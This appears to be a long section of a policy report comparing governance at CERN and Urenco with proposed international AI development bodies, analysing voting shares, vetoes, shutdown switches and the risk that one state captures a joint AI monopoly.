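International bodies can work without favouring their strongest member, as two European organisations show. CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, gives every member one vote. Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, began with three equal partners whose governments each had a veto. They differ from the IMF, the UN Security Council and Intelsat, where the United States has had special influence, and from the seabed authority and the criminal court, which it has stayed out of.

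### Votes and money at CERN

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member state has one vote in the Council, which governs the laboratory. Most decisions need a simple majority. Adopting a budget needs two thirds of the members voting, and approving a new research programme or appointing a new director needs two thirds of all members. A single state can block only a few decisions, such as admitting a new member or amending the Convention.

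Payments are far less equal, because they depend on national income. In 2026 Germany pays 20.4% of the members' contributions, Britain 15.1% and France 13.0%, according to CERN. Germany pays more than 120 times as much as Estonia but has the same vote. The 17 members that pay least together contribute under 23%, yet they have just enough votes to pass a budget against the other eight.

The large contributors have a partial safeguard in the Finance Committee, which advises the Council. Under the committee's terms of reference (CERN, 2022), the states that recommend a budget must also pay at least 70% of the contributions of those present. If every member state attends, Germany cannot block a recommendation alone, but Germany and Italy together can, with 30.1%. The Council then decides, and each state's vote there counts equally. In June 2026, for example, CERN's *Annual Progress Report of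 the Organization for the seventy-first financial year* (2026) needed the support of states paying 51% of contributions in the committee, but only a simple majority of states in the Council.

A large contributor also has informal influence, even without a veto, because the others would struggle to replace its money. Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation* reports that in 2024 Germany's research ministry said it could not afford its expected share of CERN's proposed next collider, about €4–5 billion of the €16 billion total. CERN can survive such disputes more easily because its rules require a member to pay only for the programmes it joins, although it must join at least one of the basic ones.

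### Why control of CERN is worth little

The Convention limits CERN to pure science, rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A member that somehow took over the Council could choose which machine to build next and perhaps steer some contracts to its own companies, but it could not keep the discoveries for itself.

CERN is not a monopoly either. Its members may build accelerators at home, and the Convention directs it to avoid duplicating research in their laboratories. The United States is not a member, so the Europeans never had to decide how many votes would satisfy a country much stronger than any of them.

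A joint AI developer would differ from CERN in nearly all these respects. Its systems would have military uses, and the MAGIC plan would keep its research secret even from most of its members' scientists. CERN is good evidence that members who contribute unequal amounts can accept equal votes, but only when there is little that any of them could take for itself.

### Three equal shares in Urenco

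Urenco is a harder test because the gas centrifuges it uses to make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind that splits easily. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with a few per cent of it, and bombs need roughly 90%. A centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning uranium gas at great speed.

Before 1970 uranium enrichment was mainly an American and Soviet monopoly, according to Laka's *Urenco 1970‒2020* (2020), a brochure critical of the company. But Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each spent years developing centrifuges. In a joint statement of December 1969, reprinted in Hansard (1969), the record of the British Parliament, they said each was ready for industrial production. They expected demand for nuclear fuel to grow quickly, and the British minister responsible thought they could match the American price.

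Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. Its text, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), gives each country the right to an equal stake in the joint companies. A 1969 statement had already settled that each would hold a third of the shares and the same number of board seats. The company that ran the plants would have its headquarters in Britain, and the company that designed and built them would be in West Germany. The first plants would be at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands. So no country had the whole business on its soil, which is a little like the "strategic balance" of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

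A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises the companies. Each government has one vote, the chair rotates every year, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee decides on safeguards against military use, secrecy, technology exports and the sites of major plants. Each government can therefore block the most dangerous decisions but cannot impose them on the others.

Three vetoes could have paralysed the business, but the treaty leaves most commercial decisions to the companies. It also protects a partner that wants to grow faster than the others. If customers in one country need more enrichment and the other partners will not pay for it, the companies must still meet the orders as long as that country covers the shortfall.

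The Urenco partners created a small monopoly among themselves, because each promised not to use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A partner that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies, and can go ahead alone if they do not accept within four months. This rule makes sense for keeping a company inventive, but it would ruin an AI monopoly, because a member could start any project that the joint developer had rejected as too dangerous.

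The rules on leaving are a more useful model. After ten years any partner could withdraw with a year's notice, but its duties on secrecy, safeguards and nuclear weapons would continue until the partners agreed on what would replace them.

The partnership has lasted more than half a century. Urenco's *GRI Index 2025* still lists ownership in thirds, held by the British government, the Dutch government and two German electricity companies. Urenco's *Full Year 2025 Audited Results* reports more than 50 customers in over 20 countries and orders worth €21.3 billion.

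### The British exemption

Urenco's three member countries had equal votes but not equal rights. In 1970, Britain was the only one with nuclear weapons. The treaty forbids all three to use the shared technology to help any country without nuclear weapons acquire them, including West Germany and the Netherlands. It also forbids the joint companies to make weapons-grade uranium for weapons. But it does not stop Britain from using the technology in its own military plant.

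This gap became important on 29 June 2026, when Urenco announced that the British government had asked for its help in producing reactor fuel for defence. Britain's nuclear submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains that the treaty bans only commercial centrifuge work outside the partnership, and a military plant would not be commercial.

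The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Britain had reserved this possibility when Urenco began and that the company was obliged to cooperate. It is unclear whether anyone wrote the reservation down. The Joint Committee has no explicit power to refuse. Germany, the Netherlands or France could still try to block the supply through the centrifuge manufacturer, which Urenco and a French firm own equally. However, the International Panel on Fissile Materials expects the project to proceed.

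An AI treaty that banned only commercial development would leave a similar gap with worse consequences. A member could use what it learned in the joint laboratory to build the forbidden systems for its armed forces.

### How Khan got the centrifuge designs

Sharing the technology also made it easier to steal. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for FDO, an Amsterdam subcontractor that developed centrifuge parts. Investigators concluded in a secret 1979 Dutch government report that he had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a website on the history of Dutch nuclear power. In the more cautious version that the government published, they said they could not prove beyond doubt that he had taken secrets deliberately.

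Khan later led Pakistan's enrichment project. In 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran, as Kernenergie in Nederland recounts. Diplomats said centrifuge equipment found in Libya was clearly based on designs from Urenco's Dutch and German branches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

Britain and West Germany learned about the leak late. Tam Dalyell, a British member of parliament, complained in a debate (Hansard, 1979) that people in the Netherlands had known of it for four years before anyone told either country. The Joint Committee reviewed the security rules, found them adequate in principle and arranged to monitor more closely whether the partners followed them. The committee's decisions had to be unanimous, so the Netherlands could have vetoed any that criticised its own security, though there is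 no sign that it did.

A dominant member might not have prevented the theft. Soviet spies stole secrets from the American bomb project, which the United States firmly controlled. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports that Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister in 1975 and later prime minister, claimed the CIA had asked his country to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him. This is one politician's recollection. If he was right, an outside power with no vote in Urenco influenced how a partner handled the leak.

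The theft is therefore better evidence against sharing dangerous technology widely than against equal votes. The risk from theft is greater for AI, because Pakistan still had to buy parts and build a plant after Khan came home with his knowledge, whereas a thief with a copy of the model weights would need only enough chips to run them.

### What made equality workable

Urenco's founders were of similar strength. Each had its own centrifuge programme, and none was so far ahead that it could credibly demand control as a condition of joining. There were also only three governments, which made a unanimity rule manageable, and their success fits Snidal's argument that a small group can cooperate without a dominant state. CERN has 25 members, but it relies on majority votes, and losing a vote on a physics budget seldom does a member serious harm.

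Urenco's three founders all belonged to NATO and depended on the United States for their defence, so they had little reason to fear that one partner would use the technology to attack another. Their trust had limits, and they still insisted on safeguards against using the technology to make nuclear weapons. But they did not have to solve their security problems while building a company.

Finally, Urenco had rivals. The treaty's stated aim was to give it a competitive position among the world's suppliers. American and Soviet plants already existed, and in 1973 France and four other European countries formed the enrichment company Eurodif. If one partner had taken control of Urenco, Urenco's customers could have bought fuel elsewhere.

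Two organisations are not enough to establish which of these conditions mattered most, but few of the conditions would hold in an AI monopoly that included both leading powers.

| Condition | Urenco's founders in 1970 | The United States and China today | Middle powers today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strength | Yes | No | Roughly, within a well-chosen group |
| Few members | Three | Two, though others would want seats | Depends on who joins |
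| Shared protector | The United States | None | The United States, for many of them |
| Rivals elsewhere | Yes | None, if the monopoly works | Yes |

The difference in strength might shrink if China caught up, and the two governments could keep the membership small. But they have no stronger ally to protect them both. If one took control of the joint developer, the other could not turn to a competing supplier, whereas Urenco's customers could.

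CERN and Urenco therefore disprove the claim that any workable body must give its strongest members special influence, but they do not settle the case of AI. Both avoided the problem of a dominant member because neither needed one. A body may still have to offer special terms to a state that it cannot work without and that can do well alone.

### A partnership without the leaders

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) recommends that middle powers try to repeat Urenco's success without the two leading states. The plan comes from 29 researchers and policy specialists, several at Oxford, and is meant for "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but not enough to compete alone. Abecassis and colleagues argue that such countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese systems, which their owners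 could cut off, or fall behind by refusing to use them.

The partners would pool chips, data and staff in a few main centres. Governments would oversee the project, but its managers would have enough freedom to act quickly. Members could contribute in proportion to their means, as at CERN. Their access to the resulting models might also depend on what they had contributed, whereas anyone can read CERN's results.

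The partnership would start far behind the United States. Abecassis and colleagues count the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in the other G7 countries in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. They point to European plans for five large data centres with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. They also expect the cost of a leading training run to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, although they warn that such estimates are unreliable.

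They are more confident about talent. They find that 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous, because it includes a French scientist who has settled at an American company and may not want to leave. They also cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Mistral, a French one, which built models fairly close to the best while spending less.

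Even if the partnership built excellent models, it could not by itself be a monopoly, because it has no power to forbid development in the United States or China. Its supporters do not propose that it should. They want to join the competition, and they say it need not dominate to be useful. It would also depend on chips from American companies, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, so Washington could restrict its growth much as it once restricted Europe's satellites by controlling the rockets.

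A third group of competitors could make the race worse. Abecassis and colleagues hope for the opposite, because a responsible laboratory might attract scarce researchers and force companies to improve their practices. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

If the partnership succeeded, it could still affect a later treaty by giving its members a better alternative to joining an AI monopoly on the leader's terms. Abecassis and colleagues describe its models as "valuable cards" for future negotiations. In the earlier worked example, if each weaker state could get 20 without a monopoly instead of 10, the weaker states would tolerate privileges worth only 25 to the leader, rather than 75.

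## Who would control the proposed AI bodies

Four other plans, unlike a partnership of middle powers, would try to restrict advanced AI development in the United States and China, but they differ on who would be in charge. One gives the United States a majority of the votes, and another leaves the voting rules to be decided later. A third puts the United States and China jointly in control, and the fourth lets a minority of states stop the work.

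### The terms of Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most detailed rules in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls his plan Intelsat for AGI, after the satellite organisation in which an American majority shrank by agreement. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, a stricter definition than many.

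Nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share secret intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the chip industry depends on them. Other countries and large companies could join later by buying shares. Members would stop the most advanced training outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its systems.

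Voting power depends on equity, meaning a share in the project's ownership and profits.

| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---:|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Only if the buyer is a country |

A country is in good standing if it has not tried to train a model above the agreed limit without permission and has not attacked a member. It would receive part of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would exclude countries not in good standing from AI-related trade.

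The plain-English draft treaty appended to MacAskill's plan sets the limit at 10²⁷ operations per training run, a thousand times the MAGIC plan's limit. By the same rough estimate as before, a run of that size would take a million H100 chips about a month.

### When 52% amounts to two thirds

Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could pass them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The other shareholders together have only 48% of the equity, so they could not pass a major decision if the United States opposed it.

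Whether the United States could also direct the major decisions depends on which shares carry votes. MacAskill gives it 52% of both the votes and the equity, but both figures can be right only if every share carries a vote. Companies, however, may buy shares but not vote. The project would also sell the 23% in stages, and shares carry no votes until they are sold. The 10% given to countries for good behaviour may not carry votes either, because a country needs more than 1% of the investment to sit on the governing board, and a country that receives shares for good behaviour has invested nothing.

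If the count leaves out shares without votes, the American portion grows:

| Whose shares vote | Voting shares | American portion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Founders only | 67 | 78% |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 68% |
| Founders and countries that have bought all 23 points | 90 | 58% |
| Everyone, with no companies among the buyers | 100 | 52% |

In the first two cases the United States has two thirds of the votes by itself. The turning point is 78 voting shares, because 52 is exactly two thirds of 78. If the 10% votes, other countries need to buy only a little more than one of the 23 points to take the United States below the line. If the 10% does not vote, they need to buy more than 11. Companies could make that impossible by getting there first. Once they held 12 of the 23 points, only 11 would be left for countries, and the United States would keep its two thirds for good.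 (Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring a fixed margin above the largest member's own vote.)

If every share did carry a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 points for a major decision. The eight other founders have 15 together, so if even one with an average share withheld its support, the United States would need votes from outside the founding group.

The requirement that founders agree is the more dependable restraint on the United States. A major decision would need two thirds of the nine founders, or six, so the United States would need five of the other eight, however many votes it had. Any four of those eight could block the decision, although they would hold only 7.5% of the equity if the eight divided their shares equally. If the eight divided their shares in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would probably fall below the 1% it needs for a board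 seat, but its agreement would still count as much as Germany's.

But the draft treaty leaves this requirement out. It requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, so if only the founders' shares carried votes, the United States could decide everything on its own. This is probably an oversight, because MacAskill's case for the plan depends on the other founders' ability to say no. Still, only the treaty would bind governments, not the accompanying essay. The omission would matter most at the start, when the project had sold few shares and its members were choosing a company to build the first systems.

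### Which decisions count as major

The plan lists three kinds of major decision: setting the basic aims that developers train into a model, deploying a model, and releasing its weights. The draft treaty adds six more, including the choice of company, treaty amendments, enforcement, and whether a country is in good standing.

Because enforcement is a major decision, it requires two thirds of the votes, which the other members could not gather against the United States if it broke the rules. Its votes would therefore exempt it from punishment in practice, though no clause does so. No other member could block enforcement against itself without allies.

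Several other important decisions are on neither list. The project may change the limit on outside training as AI improves. It may also approve a member's training run above the limit if the member accepts oversight to verify that the new model could not do much to automate AI research. If these are ordinary decisions, as they seem to be, the United States could license its own companies' largest runs by its own vote. The size and timing of the project's own runs are not on the lists either, although two thirds of the votes must approve a general safety policy for them.

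Countries outside the founding group would have the least protection. Together they could hold at most 33% of the equity, a third of a percentage point less than they would need to block founders who agreed among themselves. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so its reward for good standing would be a little under 1% of the equity if every country qualified. Even if China also bought all 23 percentage points on sale, it could not block anything alone.

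MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes that the United States would not accept it. He wants China to join later, and he leaves Taiwan out partly to make that easier, though Taiwan could still invest under the name Chinese Taipei. He offers China mostly economic benefits. China would have to close its most advanced projects and then trust the United States and its allies to judge its behavior. Soviet officials refused a similar position in 1946, and China has enough chips to break the ban.

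### Why MacAskill accepts an American majority

MacAskill acknowledges that his plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". He accepts this because he thinks the most likely alternative is American dominance without any foreign check, through either private companies or a government project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the central idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. This should make the plan easier for Washington to accept and quicker to operate.

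Two benefits matter most to him. A monopoly, even a short one, would let the developer slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. An international project would also make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. He reasons that few leaders of democracies want to rule as dictators, so the median leader in a group of democracies is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random.

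Invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose that each of nine leaders has a 10% chance of such ambitions, independently of the others. The chance that at least five of the nine have them is then about 1 in 1,100. (Real leaders influence one another, so the true figure would be higher.)

But the median leader's vote must count. When one member holds 52% of the vote, the median vote always belongs to that member. On ordinary decisions, an American president with bad intentions would therefore meet no more resistance from foreign votes than in a national project. The safeguard works only for major decisions, and reliably only if the United States needs the other founders' agreement, a condition the draft treaty lacks.

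MacAskill adds physical safeguards to the voting rules. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. If these safeguards worked, they could restrain the United States more than the votes would, because a single founder with a working switch could interrupt even an ordinary decision. MacAskill suspects that the United States might not accept this. He suggests a milder version in which each founder would own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

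The arrangement is also meant to be temporary. The draft treaty calls for permanent terms within five years of the creation of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. It does not set a voting rule for adopting them, and once AGI existed, the United States might have little reason to give up its majority.

### What Washington would get from it

The United States would share the cost with the eight other founders, who would contribute about $150 billion to a $1 trillion project. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if the trend continues, and he wants the project's runs to be three or even ten times larger than they would otherwise be. The United States would also secure its supply of chips and find it easier to recruit foreign scientists, who might hesitate to help one country dominate the world.

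Other countries could use threats as well. They could withhold chip-making equipment, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI, or start a joint programme of their own, much as Europeans created Airbus to compete with Boeing. The first threat is serious. Nvidia designs most AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. The *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, describes this supply chain.

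Forethought admits that such threats look far-fetched today. MacAskill thinks they would become more plausible if governments expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly, since a country left behind might lose everything. But he thinks American leaders probably won't expect this. He also says the threats may not need to be very credible, because the plan asks so little of the United States. That is a fair point about getting agreement, but it also means the other founders would get little.

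### MacAskill's own doubts

He describes the plan as tentative and says many details are probably wrong. He also calls the choice of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and his only defense of it is that it may be the one feasible way to get any international control.

He also sees trade-offs between an international project and the other options. It would restrain the United States more than a national project would, but would bring more bureaucracy and more people who could leak secrets. It would race less than competing private companies, but would concentrate more power. A United Nations project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but he considers it less feasible and worries that disagreements in the Security Council would paralyse it.

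MacAskill has grown more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI's ability to improve its own software will speed up progress only modestly, and that companies will make their systems safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Both changes weaken the case for any monopoly. Forethought does not currently plan to continue the research.

### MAGIC leaves the question open

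The MAGIC plan is much vaguer about who would govern its laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues do not propose a council, a voting rule or a veto, and they set aside whether governments would accept the plan.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion the project with a first group of supporters. Those states would have to promise early on that every other country could take part. Weaker states would join, they argue, because they could then "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development". The proposal has no voting rule, so it is hard to say how they would exercise that influence. If the two champions each had a veto, the arrangement would resemble the UN Security Council. If every country had one vote, the many small states would control a laboratory that depended on the two large ones.

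Somebody would have to judge whether the laboratory's models were safe enough for it to move on, decide when to lower the limit on outside training, and divide what could be very large profits. Governments could clash over each decision. If the member states had no agreed way to settle these disputes, the laboratory's managers would probably decide, at least at first.

Hausenloy and colleagues would choose the laboratory's scientists by their expertise, possible conflicts of interest and security checks, while trying to keep the group internationally representative. Those criteria could easily conflict with representation. A country with many experienced AI researchers would have more candidates with the required expertise, and whoever ran the security checks could exclude another country's candidates for reasons the other countries could not examine.

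Hausenloy and colleagues also consider replacing the single site with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Their aim is to encourage new ideas, but they warn that the change would make security and control harder. Having several sites could also stop one host from controlling everything, although a host that broke away would then have a working laboratory.

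Formally, MAGIC has no dominant member, and its ban exempts nobody. But each government would police its own cloud companies, with other members checking that it had done so, and the United States would do most of that work. A member could therefore easily dominate informally.

### MIRI's council of two

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published through MIRI in November 2025 would not create a joint AI developer, so there would be none for anyone to take control of. Its governing body would still be very powerful because it would decide what AI development the rest of the world could do.

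An Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve short-notice inspections and appoint the head of a technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and MIRI says they might remain its only ones. The council could act only if both agreed. Either could also veto any decision of the technical body, which would track chips, inspect data centres and update the detailed rules.

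The United States and China would have equal power, and Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up the American lead. They treat both countries as essential, and estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side could refuse. A Japanese company training a medium-sized model in Osaka would therefore need permission from both the United States and China. The technical body could make approval easier for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. The council could invite other countries to join its discussions, but they would not vote.

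### How a veto could weaken the ban

A veto over tightening the rules is more dangerous than a veto over new training runs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. If that continued for three years, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 27 times as much computation today. The members would have to keep lowering the limit, and either council member could veto each reduction.

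The agreement deals with this partly by banning much of the research that produces such improvements. The head of the technical body may also lower the limit at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A country that secretly expected to benefit from a higher limit could wait for the lower one to lapse. An alternative would be to keep an emergency limit in force until both countries agreed to lift it, so that disagreement would leave the lower limit in place.

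The veto would also protect the two council members from punishment. On a plain reading, China could block an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block one in Texas. MIRI says that the council may act as a neutral arbitrator in disputes and confirm violations, but a council that needs the accused country's consent is hardly neutral. India or France would have no such protection if the United States and China agreed that it had broken the rules.

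States could also enforce the rules themselves, without going through the council. The United States and China would each use their own intelligence agencies to check on the other. A state with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superhuman AI could impose sanctions or, in an emergency or after trying everything else, attack the facilities. The council would review cyber and military attacks to judge whether they had been necessary and proportionate. Neither leading power could therefore veto retaliation, and Lippmann and others made a similar argument about the atomic plan of 1946. In practice, the serious penalty for a great power would be a dangerous confrontation with another one.

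Members could leave with a year's notice. During that year, the council and the technical body could act to ensure that the departing country did not keep the means to build superhuman AI, and the country would have to cooperate. But if the United States or China kept its council seat during that time, it could veto actions directed at itself.

### More members, more vetoes

The council could admit other states with significant power or special leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the number small so that the rules can change quickly. Suppose each member has an 80% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others. Two members would both accept it 64% of the time, but five would all accept it only 33% of the time. A larger council would be less of a private arrangement between two powers, but it would change the rules much more slowly.

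The plan may only postpone the argument about a joint developer. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for ending the ban could be a cautious AI project under global monitoring, but they do not settle who would run it. The United States and China would be in a strong position to decide, because both would have to agree to end the ban.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign today. They suggest starting with smaller steps. For example, the two governments could first jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then share information about chips and warn each other before large training runs.

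### A switch in many hands

The last plan, a 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign deterrence", tries to remove the protection that a veto gives to powerful states. It builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the attempt before it succeeded.

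The multi-sovereign plan would add an international organisation to this deterrent. The organisation would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few secure sites, supervise the development of safe systems there, and monitor how members used them. It would begin with a strong executive, modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries jointly managed their coal and steel industries from the early 1950s. Member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them.

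The organisation could punish a country for a minor violation by restricting its access to the organisation's best models, and for a very serious one by restricting its access to chips in general. Harsher penalties would need more votes. States could also act without the organisation. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could use remote switches to turn off chips anywhere, and in extreme cases a state with the means could bomb a data centre. The organisation would therefore build its data centres far from cities.

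The threshold is deliberately low. In an organisation of 40 members, 12 could stop a dangerous project even if the other 28 wanted to continue, so the United States could not prevent a shutdown with a veto or a friendly majority. But one hostile government could not use the switches alone. The executive would still direct the work, within limits that the members set.

The 30% rule has a weakness, however, because the organisation would control the chips that run AI systems as well as those that train them. If hospitals, banks and factories came to depend on those chips, switching them off would do much more than delay research. Twelve countries could threaten to switch them off unless the others met some unrelated demand, and so direct what the others do as well as block it.

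Every member would have the same right to bomb a data centre, but France could carry out such a threat and Estonia could not. Military strength would therefore give some members influence that no voting rule could take away. Nuclear-armed members could also better deter attacks on their own sites. The plan's author argues that France, Britain and other European countries should use warnings of such bombing to press the United States and China to join. That would risk a war before the organisation existed, and the author is not sure it would do more good than harm.

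Unlike the other plans, this one offers poorer countries a share of computing power that would not depend only on how many chips they had when they joined. Its organisation would set quotas that also took account of population and need. That might attract India or Brazil, but it would be much harder to sell to the United States, which has most of the chips.

The table compares the four designs by their written rules and omits informal influence. Intelsat for AGI has two rows because the plan and its draft treaty differ.

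| Design | Who can direct it | Who can block it | Who is exempt in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI, in the main plan | The United States, on ordinary decisions | On major decisions, the United States or any four other founders | The United States, which can block penalties |
| Intelsat for AGI, in the draft treaty | The United States on everything, until other countries hold enough voting shares | The United States; others only once they hold enough voting shares | The United States |
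| MAGIC | Undecided | Undecided | Nobody on paper |
| MIRI's agreement | The United States and China together | Either of them | Both, from the council's penalties but not from retaliation |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence | An executive that the members appoint | About 30% of the members, or one state willing to use force | Nobody on paper, though nuclear powers are harder to punish |

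## Why a monopoly open to capture may be worse than none

The proposals for international AI bodies differ on who should be in charge, but all would require most countries to give up building the most advanced AI. If one member then captured the joint developer for its own ends, the others could be worse off than if they had never joined, because they would have closed the programmes that might have let them resist.

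### How members could lose the means to resist

Suppose that Germany, Japan and twenty other countries close their advanced AI programmes and send their chips and best researchers to a joint developer. For a year or two they could still change their minds. After ten years their chips would be obsolete, their researchers would have settled elsewhere, and the joint developer would be a decade ahead of anything they could start at home. Each country would have had a modest programme to fall back on at the start, but almost nothing by then.

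The captor would also gain more than dominant members of earlier organisations did. American influence over the IMF affected who got loans and on what terms, and a captured criminal court would still need governments to arrest people. Whoever captured a joint AI developer would have the AI systems themselves, and with the model weights and enough chips it could run them without anyone's permission. (A ban without a joint developer avoids this particular danger, because there is no shared system to seize.)

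Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, including workers who can strike and soldiers who can refuse to fire. Strong countries also need weaker ones. European objections to American plans for Intelsat mattered because the system needed European ground stations. AI that could replace workers and soldiers would free its controller from much of this dependence.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, consider an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself so quickly that AGI soon leads to systems far more capable than any person. The first project to reach that point might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other state without bloodshed, which would effectively make it a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative, and say it depends on how fast and how long AI improves, and on whether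 one project can do it without outside help.

Capture might also be permanent. Intelsat's other members ended the American majority after nine years because they still had money, customers and growing technical skill. If a member that captured an AI monopoly needed nothing from the others, and could detect and stop any attempt to build a rival system, it would have no reason to renegotiate.

The argument is much weaker if AI improves slowly. A country that captured the monopoly would still need Dutch chip-making machines, foreign markets and its own citizens' work, and the other members could use that dependence to bargain.

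### The joining example without a way out

In the earlier example, equal votes gave each of the five weaker states 25, and the leader could demand privileges worth up to 75 because each of the others could get 10 on its own. The limit rises as their programmes decay:

| State of the weaker members' programmes | Each could get by leaving | Most the leader could take through privileges | Leader's total |
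|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Still running | 10 | 75 | 120 |
| Closed for several years | 2 | 115 | 160 |
| Beyond revival | 0 | 125 | 170 |

In the last row the leader takes everything the monopoly produces, and the others have no better alternative than to stay. Their gain could even be negative, because a leader with overwhelming military power could also take things they owned before they joined.

Stone's model relies on weaker members being able to withdraw, which gives the leader a reason not to override the rules too often. In an international AI monopoly, withdrawing would greatly harm the weaker members and might not harm the leader at all.

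Sensible governments would consider this before signing. Suppose the leader asks for privileges worth 15, so each of the others expects 22 if the leader keeps its word and nothing if the leader captures the monopoly. If staying out yields 10, joining is better as long as the chance of capture is below about 55%. If the leader asks for privileges worth 60, each of the others expects only 13 if the leader keeps its word, so joining is better only if the chance of capture is below about 23%. A greedy leader therefore makes joining less attractive even if its extra privileges don't make capture easier.

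Members could try to protect themselves by keeping their programmes ready to restart quickly, but this would also help a country that wanted to cheat.

### Why institutions without competitors are slow to change

Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* compares international institutions to firms. A firm with many competitors must satisfy its customers or lose them. Similarly, an institution must give dissatisfied members more influence if they can easily go elsewhere. If they can't, the institution can resist change for decades.

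Development aid is competitive because almost any government or charity can give it. Rescuing countries from financial crises is harder, because it takes a lot of money at short notice, access to sensitive information, and a membership broad enough to make harsh conditions politically acceptable. As Lipscy argued in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015), members of an institution with few competitors have poor alternatives to it, which makes it difficult to redistribute influence.

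Lipscy mainly compares the World Bank with the IMF. By 1980 Japan had the world's second-largest economy but ranked only fifth in IMF votes, according to Stanford News Service's *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*. In the early 1980s Japan began demanding more votes and more jobs for its citizens in both organisations, and threatened to withhold money. The World Bank, which worked in the more competitive field, met its demands much faster than the IMF did. When members think the IMF is unfair, the difficulty of creating a rival "effectively locks them in", Lipscy told the Stanford News Service.

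An AI monopoly would be an extreme case, because its members would outlaw competition. By Lipscy's reasoning, a country whose importance grew after the treaty would find it very hard to gain more influence.

But slow change can also protect weak members. If the leader's strength grew after the treaty, a hard-to-change voting rule would hold it to its original share of votes. Even when members can leave, doing so is an unreliable way to force reform. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in the mid-1980s and predicted that this would speed up reform, but Lipscy dates serious reform to 1999. His evidence is good support for the claim that members without alternatives lose bargaining power. But it concerns votes and jobs, so it is little help in judging how likely a powerful member is to seize an organisation outright.

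### Dictatorship without foreign rivals

The economist Bryan Caplan makes a related argument about world government in a 2005 post on the website Econlib. He asks why the worst totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Hitler ruled for less than thirteen years before he lost a war. The Soviet government killed far fewer people after Stalin died, and the Chinese returned to fairly normal lives after Mao's death.

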